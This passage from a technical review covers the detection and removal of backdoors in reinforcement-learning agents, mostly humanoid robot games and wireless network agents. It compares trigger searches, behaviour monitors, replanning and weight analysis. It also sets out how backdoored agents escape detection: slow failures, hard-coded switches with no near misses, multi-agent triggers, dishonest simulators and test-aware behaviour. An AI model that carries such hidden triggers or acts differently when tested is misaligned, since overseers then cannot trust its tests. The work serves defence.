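It is less clear whether an attacker could use a cryptographic trigger in the race. A common type of digital signature has 512 bits, which would take 31 steps to send if each of a humanoid's 17 joints conveyed one bit per step by moving one way or the other. It would probably take longer, because real joints cannot fully reverse direction at every step. The agent would also have to read the bits correctly despite small variations in the movement. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make a signature backdoor tolerate small disturbances, and they show that shallow neural networks can check some kinds of signature. An attacker who can write the agent's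 weights directly might therefore be able to build such a trigger, though none of the agents used to test the search methods has one.

The wireless network is closer to the classifier setting because the attacker's phone can send precise numbers instead of conveying them through a body's movements.

A defender who cannot find a trigger may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is sometimes possible with queries alone. Its method for cleaning a whole model requires the correct outputs to be close to a function with a particular mathematical structure, and there is no obvious reason why a humanoid's movements would have it.

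### How trained Trojans differ from the worst case

Srivastava's limits assume that the model behaves exactly like a safe one on every input that is not a trigger. Trained Trojan agents do not meet this condition, because they also respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

In Chen and colleagues' results, PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse succeeded 8 to 73 times as often as random search on the humanoids and the wireless agents. With 1,000 episodes per seed, random search's success rate is about equal to mε, the limit for a randomly scattered trigger. The two methods could not have exceeded that limit if the working sequences had been scattered at random and near misses had no effect. For agents like these, a guided search that finds no trigger is therefore much stronger evidence that none exists than the worst-case theory suggests.

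Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Srivastava also says an extension covers partial leakage, but it only makes the triggered behaviour harder to distinguish from normal behaviour. It still requires identical behaviour on all other inputs, so it does not cover agents that respond to sequences close to the trigger.

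There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that an attacker could plant a cryptographic trigger by BackdooRL's method. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can teach a model the trigger condition only through labelled training examples. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the condition from those examples, so a defender with as many examples and full access to the model could learn it too. If a condition is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

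Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger condition rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it was a cryptographically hard key. BackdooRL's agents also learn their triggers from recorded examples, so the same reasoning probably applies to them, although Kaneko did not test game-playing agents.

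This does not guarantee that a search will find the trigger. Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger, which a defender with a suspect robot lacks. Some rules are easy to learn from examples but nearly impossible to find by chance, such as one requiring the opponent's left elbow to be at one precise angle on each of ten consecutive steps. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

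The defender therefore has to judge how likely each kind of backdoor is. For example, the wireless agent started with a 10% chance of having a backdoor. If one in five possible backdoors is of a kind the search can never find, three clean searches would reduce that chance to about 2.3%, compared with 0.2% if the search could find every kind. Further searches could never bring it below about 2.2%, so the defender would then learn more from a different kind of test than from more seeds.

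### Reporting a negative result

A report that says only "no backdoor found" leaves out most of what a reader needs. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, reports a null result more fully. Its evaluator produced no false detections among 20 components, which the paper reports as an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, at 95% confidence under its sampling conditions. The paper adds that this result does not mean the rate is zero.

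For a trigger search, the report should state how the tester drew the opponent's actions, how many independent rollouts there were, which starting positions they covered and what counted as a failure. It should then give the largest ε that the test did not exclude. A report on a random search might read:

We ran 100,000 rollouts against the frozen humanoid policy, each from a new random starting position. The opponent performed ten actions drawn uniformly from its full range, then stood still for 50 steps. The policy never fell, and we discarded no rollouts. At 95% confidence, this result excludes a failure rate above 3 in 100,000 under these conditions. The result does not bound how often the policy would fail against an opponent who knows a trigger.

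If the tester used several samplers, such as random actions, a motionless opponent and slightly altered normal play, the tester should report the number of rollouts and the limit separately for each. Combined figures could hide that the tester ran one sampler only a few times.

A report on a guided search needs different figures. If 25 independent searches find nothing, the tester can exclude, at 95% confidence, a per-seed success rate above 11.3% for that search on that agent. The report should also give the search's success rate on known Trojan agents, how the attacker planted those backdoors, and the search's false-alarm rate on clean agents. If the tester also wants a limit on ε, the simplest way to get one is to run a separate batch of random rollouts.

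Many agents will fail some tests, so a tester cannot always report zero failures. For this case, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure, and updates the bound as results come in. The tester can stop once the bound falls below a threshold chosen in advance. For a robot, the tester might group falls by the movement that caused them and continue until a new group is sufficiently unlikely. The basic version assumes that tests are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so it too can miss a trigger that an attacker has deliberately hidden.

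The report should also identify the exact version of the agent and state that the result applies only to the conditions tested. Singh shows why with a simulated team of robots controlled by language models. An attacker who could interfere with the robots waited until the robots had passed their assessment. In 34 of the 36 episodes that followed, the robots received commands that would have brought them too close together.

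## Triggers that the search misses, and what other access adds

A search by simulation assumes that the agent fails and loses reward soon after the trigger, that sequences close to the trigger have some effect, and that the simulator is trustworthy and can reproduce whatever sets off the backdoor. An attacker can try to violate any of these assumptions. A defender who can also see the agent's action probabilities, monitor it in use or read its weights has other ways to find or stop a backdoor, but most of them need trusted examples of normal behaviour.

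### Slow failures

Guo and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse against an attacker who knew how it worked. They built one Trojan agent for each of the four games, and all four escaped detection. The searches could run for 5,000 iterations, twice as many as PolicyCleanse needed to classify every agent correctly in the main experiments.

Escaping the search weakened the attack's effect by more than 19.6% compared with the ordinary BackdooRL attack, and the agents took 14% to 59% more steps to fail. In every game except the humanoid race, triggered agents did almost as well as they did without the trigger.

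Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have little reason to use this method, partly because a slower failure gives people more time to notice it and take control. That reason is not convincing for a fast robot. The original failing policy for running humanoids took 54 steps to lose, so 59% more would be 86 steps. At 20 steps a second, a supervisor would gain 1.6 seconds. The attack's reduced effect is a better argument, but the evidence for it comes from only four agents and one way of evading the search. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might escape detection and still work well.

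A longer wait after the opponent's movements might catch slower failures. Extending it from 50 to 100 steps would cover a humanoid that takes 86 steps to fall, but would lengthen each rollout from 60 to 110 steps. The agent would also have more time to fall by accident, so the defender would have to repeat the checks on clean agents with the longer wait. Varying the wait at random would make it harder for an attacker to plan around a known cut-off. Guo and colleagues did not test whether either change would have exposed their four agents.

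Chen and colleagues report no test of Plan2Cleanse against an informed attacker. Their search scores a humanoid sequence only over its ten steps, so it could well miss a slow failure too.

### Backdoors that leave the reward alone

A backdoor does not have to lower the agent's reward. A trigger might make a delivery robot detour past a particular building and still arrive on time. A search that maximises lost reward would have nothing to guide it towards that trigger, and would not detect the trigger even if it tried the right sequence by chance.

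Chen and colleagues answer that a defender can replace the reward with any measure of unwanted behaviour, such as entering a restricted area, and run the same search. This works if the defender thinks of the behaviour in advance. BehaviorGuard, by Yu and colleagues, instead checks whether the agent's choices look unusual, without using the reward.

BehaviorGuard needs the probability that the agent gives to each of its K possible actions at every step. For each action k, it works out z_k, the number of standard deviations between this probability and its average in clean runs. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the drift score for the step is half the sum of the squares:

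$$D = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2}{2}$$

Suppose an agent has three actions, with average probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% in clean runs and standard deviations of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points. At one step the probabilities are 60%, 25% and 15%. Each is one standard deviation from its average, so the score is 1.5. At another step they are 10%, 10% and 80%, which are 6, 2 and 14 standard deviations away, and the score is 118.

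To score a whole run, BehaviorGuard combines the average drift score with the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean runs. It raises an alarm if the combined score is higher than in 95% of clean runs. A single alarm is not enough to conclude that an agent has a hidden trigger, because about one clean run in 20 will cause a false alarm. A defender who watched 20 independent clean runs would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one false alarm.

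In competitive games, an agent's choices vary with its opponent, so drift alone is a less reliable sign of a trigger. Yu and colleagues add a measure of how abruptly the drift pattern changes from one step to the next. They tested BehaviorGuard with this measure on BackdooRL agents, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes in each of three games (You Shall Not Pass, sumo and the ant race). With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean episodes, it caught 88% to 92% of the triggered ones, compared with 45% to 52% without the added measure.

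These figures show how well BehaviorGuard detects a backdoor while it is active. Yu and colleagues also report that Trojan agents' behavior drifts even when no trigger is present, because training an agent to respond reliably to a trigger slightly alters its ordinary choices. If so, a defender could detect the backdoor without finding the trigger, which a search by simulation cannot do.

The direction of the drift depends on the game. In the Atari game Breakout, a Trojan agent's scores are more spread out than a clean agent's, which lie close together. In sumo, the Trojan agent's scores are unusually concentrated, while the clean agent's are spread out. A defender therefore cannot rely on large scores alone and has to know the clean pattern for each game.

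That knowledge must come from a different agent. If the defender calculates the averages from the suspect agent's own untriggered runs, those runs will show no drift from them. Yu and colleagues describe a defender who has only the finished policy, but detecting drift without a trigger would also require a trusted agent for the same game. Even for triggered runs, they acknowledge that the clean statistics may need recalculating when the opponents change or someone updates the policy.

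The need for probabilities is also a problem for robots, because their actions are continuous and there is no short list of probabilities to put into the formula. Yu and colleagues report results for robot games but leave an extension to continuous actions for future work, so it is unclear how they calculated the score for those games. The centre of the bell curve for each joint's action would be a natural substitute, but a query service that returns only the chosen action does not reveal that either.

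Yu and colleagues tested an attack that limits how far the attacker alters rewards during training, to represent backdoors that keep the reward looking normal. BehaviorGuard restored all the performance that the agents had lost to the trigger, while two defences that reconstruct triggers restored 72% and 64%. But an agent whose training rewards looked normal may still score abnormally when triggered in a test, so the result does not show how often a reward-based search would miss such a backdoor.

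### Triggers with no near misses

BackdooRL's agents are easier to test because they also respond to sequences that only resemble the trigger. An explicit switch in a program could respond only to the exact trigger. *PolicyGuard*, a 2026 paper with the same lead author as PolicyCleanse, compares the usual backdoor, which is trained into a network, with one in which a hard-coded rule switches the agent to a failing policy when the trigger appears.

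The paper measures detection with the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored step higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the ant race and three humanoid games. SHINE, a defence from 2024, needs the complete episode before it can evaluate any step.

| Detector | Trained backdoor | Hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|
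| PolicyCleanse | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.859 | 0.878 |

PolicyCleanse did no better than guessing on the hard-coded backdoors. *PolicyGuard* attributes this to the lack of learned parameters for an optimisation method to exploit. But PolicyCleanse never uses the target agent's parameters, and it could in principle optimise against a hard-coded switch as well as against a network. More likely, the switch does not respond to near misses, so the search gets no sign that it is getting closer to the trigger. If so, the result is the closest thing to an experimental example of the theoretical limits on black-box testing.

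The test has two weaknesses as evidence for this. PolicyCleanse was designed to search for triggers, not to label individual steps, so it had to be adapted for the comparison. The paper also does not report how closely an opponent had to match the hard-coded trigger. Anyone who can read the program would see the switch, so this backdoor mainly threatens customers who can only query the agent.

PolicyGuard avoids the problem by learning what the agent normally does and measuring how unfamiliar each new step is, instead of searching for a trigger. It first collects 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in a clean environment. A recurrent network then turns each step, along with everything before it, into a point h in an abstract space. Finally, a statistical model called a Gaussian process learns to predict the final reward from these points. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

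The uncertainty is low near points from normal play and rises with distance. For a single reference point z, and leaving out one correction term, it is

$$U = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\|h-z\|^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

where ℓ sets the distance at which two steps stop looking alike. A step half of ℓ away has an uncertainty of 0.22, and one twice ℓ away has an uncertainty of 0.98. The full model uses hundreds of reference points.

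The model needs complete games as input, but an alarm is useful only before the game ends. PolicyGuard therefore adds endings from recorded normal games to the game so far. It calculates the uncertainty of the current step with each ending and averages the middle half of the results. About 64 endings were enough for the best performance. The tests used only the first four steps after the backdoor became active, when an alarm would still leave time to prevent the failure.

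An AUROC of 0.859 can still mean many false alarms when the detector judges every step. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for triggers performed by an opponent, but for another backdoor in Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of the bad steps and raised a false alarm on 10.1% of the normal ones. At that rate, a 100-step game would produce about ten false alarms. If the steps were independent, requiring four alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 10,000, but would catch only 32% of attacks within their first four steps. Neighbouring steps share most of their history, so both figures would probably be higher.

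PolicyGuard also needs a lot of data. Its 20,000 episodes can contain 4 million steps, 400 times as many as a full tree search uses on one humanoid seed. But it held up fairly well against an informed attacker in tests on two humanoid games. An attacker who tried to evade it could not keep the attack effective, normal play intact and the uncertainty low at the same time.

The paper describes a method that learns from the suspect agent's own normal games, so the defender would not need a separate clean agent. In the experiments, however, the training games came from policies other than the ones tested, so the results do not directly measure this use.

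### Correcting the agent during play

PolicyGuard only raises an alarm, while Plan2Cleanse's protective mode, which Chen and colleagues call replanning, also corrects the agent. During play, a quick geometric check tests whether the opponent's latest action lies in a region around a trigger action that the tree search found beforehand. If it does not, the agent plays as usual.

If the action lies in such a region, the program copies the current situation into a simulator and tries 500 four-step continuations, or about 2,000 simulated steps per correction. One starts with the agent's own choice. The others add small random changes to the agent's first few actions and then let the agent continue by itself. The program executes the first action of the continuation with the highest return.

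Replanning protected the humanoid agents better than retraining with PolicyCleanse did. When the opponent used a trigger, the Trojan agents won 34.7% of their games without protection, 39.7% after retraining and 53.3% with replanning. In the wireless network, replanning kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second even with the less responsive backdoors, close to a benign agent's 12.1.

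The humanoids' 53.3% is higher than a benign agent's 47.0%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that replanning both counters the backdoor and makes the robot more stable. That is plausible, since a player that can simulate 500 continuations before acting has an advantage over one that cannot. But some of the 18.6-point gain may then come from this general advantage rather than from countering the backdoor. Adding the same replanning to a benign agent would help separate the two effects.

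For ants, replanning reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trigger's effects are subtler and more spread out in this game. The agent's memory may be another reason. Replanning changes the agent's actions, but the agent still observes the trigger. When the opponent returns to normal movements, replanning stops and the agent may still be in its failing state. BackdooRL's failing ants took an average of 223 steps to lose, so much of the damage could come after that point.

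Continuing to replan for the rest of the game would test this explanation. This would take a lot of computation, since 200 more corrections would require 400,000 simulated steps.

The time a single correction takes depends mostly on how the defender runs the agent. Standard MuJoCo reached 650,000 steps a second on a laptop processor, so the physics for 2,000 steps would take about 3 milliseconds, plus the time to run the agent's network. A customer using a query service that answers 20 times a second would wait 100 seconds, and the robot would have fallen by then. Replanning also requires an accurate copy of the current situation, including the agent's memory.

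Replanning offers no protection against triggers that the search missed, because it starts only near known ones.

### Conditions that the simulator leaves out

The simulator for Run to Goal contains only a flat field and one opponent, so a trigger that required a slope, a wet floor or a third robot could never appear in it, however many seeds the defender tried. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that ran the full pollution controls only when it detected a laboratory emissions test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

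The defender can add some of the missing conditions. A simple change is to start searches from saved mid-game positions as well as from the beginning, since some triggers, like BackdooRL's in sumo, come later in a match. Varying the ground, the lighting and the other robots' bodies would cover more possibilities, but an attacker could still choose a condition the defender didn't include.

Triggers that several agents perform together are much harder to find by chance. Suppose a backdoor requires two humanoids to act at once, and a random sequence succeeds for each of them 3 times in 100,000. If their movements are independent, both succeed together about once in 1.1 billion attempts. A search that controls only one of them can set off the backdoor only if the other happens to perform its part.

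Yu and colleagues tested a trigger of this general kind, made up of movements by several agents, in cooperative games. BehaviorGuard restored 95% of the lost performance, compared with 84% for SHINE and 82% for BIRD, a defence from 2023. BehaviorGuard has an advantage here because it monitors how the agent responds to actual events and does not need to reconstruct the trigger.

Monitoring an agent in use can reveal triggers that a simulator left out, but new conditions also cause false alarms. *PolicyGuard* measures how unfamiliar an agent's behaviour is, and a robot on its first wet floor will probably behave unfamiliarly even when no trigger is present. The paper acknowledges that the place where an agent works may differ greatly from the clean environment, and that nobody has validated its uncertainty measure on physical robots with noisy sensors. A period of supervised use in the real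 setting would give the defender a baseline of normal behaviour, provided that no attacker was active during it.

### A dishonest simulator

Everything a defender sees in a search, including the states, rewards and falls, comes from the simulator. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that a simulator's developer can plant backdoors in agents that other people train in it, and that these backdoors also work on physical robots. Their experiments used single observations as triggers and did not test sequences of an opponent's actions.

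This undermines other defences as well as the search. Rathbun and colleagues point out that defences which compare the agent with clean data do not apply, because the environment that would supply the data is hostile. BehaviorGuard's averages and PolicyGuard's 20,000 episodes would be suspect if they came from such a simulator. Replanning would be suspect too, because it would use the simulator to choose the agent's actions.

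Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators as an immediate precaution, so that the defender can inspect the code, though they note that inspection can fail. They also expect the attack to be very hard to detect during training.

A defender can also test the agent in a second simulator from an unrelated developer. If the agent behaves well in one simulator but often fails in the other against the same opponent, something is wrong with the agent or with one of the simulators. Even untampered simulators handle contact and friction differently, so individual sequences will often give different results. The defender should therefore compare failure rates over many games and, where possible, check both simulators against recordings from the physical system.

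### Reading the weights

A defender with the agent's weights can look for a backdoor without relying on a simulator. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a US intelligence research programme that began work on the problem in 2020. The programme identified two main ways to detect a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse are versions of trigger inversion that do not need the weights.

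Weight analysis is fast, and Reese and colleagues report that it works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of other models to compare with. The robots in these games use small models. A two-layer LSTM of the size that Guo and colleagues used has about 400,000 weights, far fewer than a language model. The reference set is harder to obtain because a buyer of a single policy would have to train many clean and Trojan agents for the same game. The supplier's training method would be preferable, since differences in training can also leave traces in the weights.

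The programme found that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in its competitions, especially as the models grew larger, although it takes more computation. It also found that a technique for one kind of model often fails on another. The programme tested reinforcement-learning agents among other models, but its main findings do not include separate results for them, so those findings are weak evidence about triggers that an opponent performs.

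Having the weights does not guarantee a repair either. According to Reese and colleagues, removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance is still an unsolved problem. The programme also confirmed that models develop natural weaknesses that an attacker can exploit like planted ones, so access to the weights is not enough to tell whether someone planted a weakness.

BIRD and SHINE use a reinforcement-learning agent's weights, and both reconstruct a trigger and then retrain the agent to resist it. BIRD also needs clean data and, according to *PolicyGuard*, the agent's value network. Yu and colleagues tested BIRD, SHINE and BehaviorGuard on BackdooRL agents. When BehaviorGuard detects five unusual steps in a row, it starts replacing about half of the agent's actions with typical ones from the same moment in clean runs. The table shows the share of games that the Trojan agents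 won.

| Game | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BIRD | Trigger, SHINE | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 33.0% | 15.9% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |

All three defences recovered most of the lost wins. BehaviorGuard's result is surprising because its replacement actions depend on the time rather than the robot's posture. A humanoid leaning left at step 80 may receive an action that suited an upright one. One would expect this to make the robot fall more often, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

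Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published performance on Atari games, even after using the official code and exchanging several emails with its first author, and they left it out of their comparison. Yu and colleagues report good results with SHINE, as does *PolicyGuard*, so the failure may come from a difference in settings. Still, it suggests that a defender cannot expect SHINE to work without careful tuning.

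Many defences for reinforcement learning have been tested mainly on image patches, as the next table shows. Provable Defense (2022) tries to filter the trigger out of each observation using clean data. Neural Cleanse (2019) reconstructs patches and was designed for image classifiers.

| Defence | Needs | Tests on opponents' actions | Tests on image patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities, clean statistics | Three robot games | Four Atari games |
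| PolicyGuard | Clean environment, 20,000 episodes | Four robot games | Three Atari games |
| Replanning | Simulator during play, known triggers | Two robot races | Two Atari games |
| BIRD | Weights, clean data | Three robot games | Yes |
| SHINE | Weights | Four robot games | Yes, one failed reproduction |
| Provable Defense | Clean data | None in these comparisons | Yes |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights, clean data | None in these comparisons | Yes |

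Chen and colleagues found little difference between the better defences against image-patch triggers. In their version of Pong, an episode ends at the first point, and the Trojan agents scored an average of 1.00 without the trigger and 0.03 with it. Replanning raised the triggered score to 0.95, compared with 0.96 for BIRD and 0.97 for Provable Defense. Neural Cleanse did not help. BIRD and Provable Defense each have the same mean and standard deviation with and without the trigger, which would be very unlikely if the two conditions were tested on separate sets of games.

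Replanning became less effective as the patch grew, with its Pong score falling from 0.99 for a 3-by-3-pixel patch to 0.75 for a 5-by-5 one. Patches are still much easier to find than movements, so success against them is little reason to expect success against an opponent's movements. Chen and colleagues have to check only 49 cells of the screen to locate a patch, whereas a ten-step humanoid trigger has 170 continuous values.
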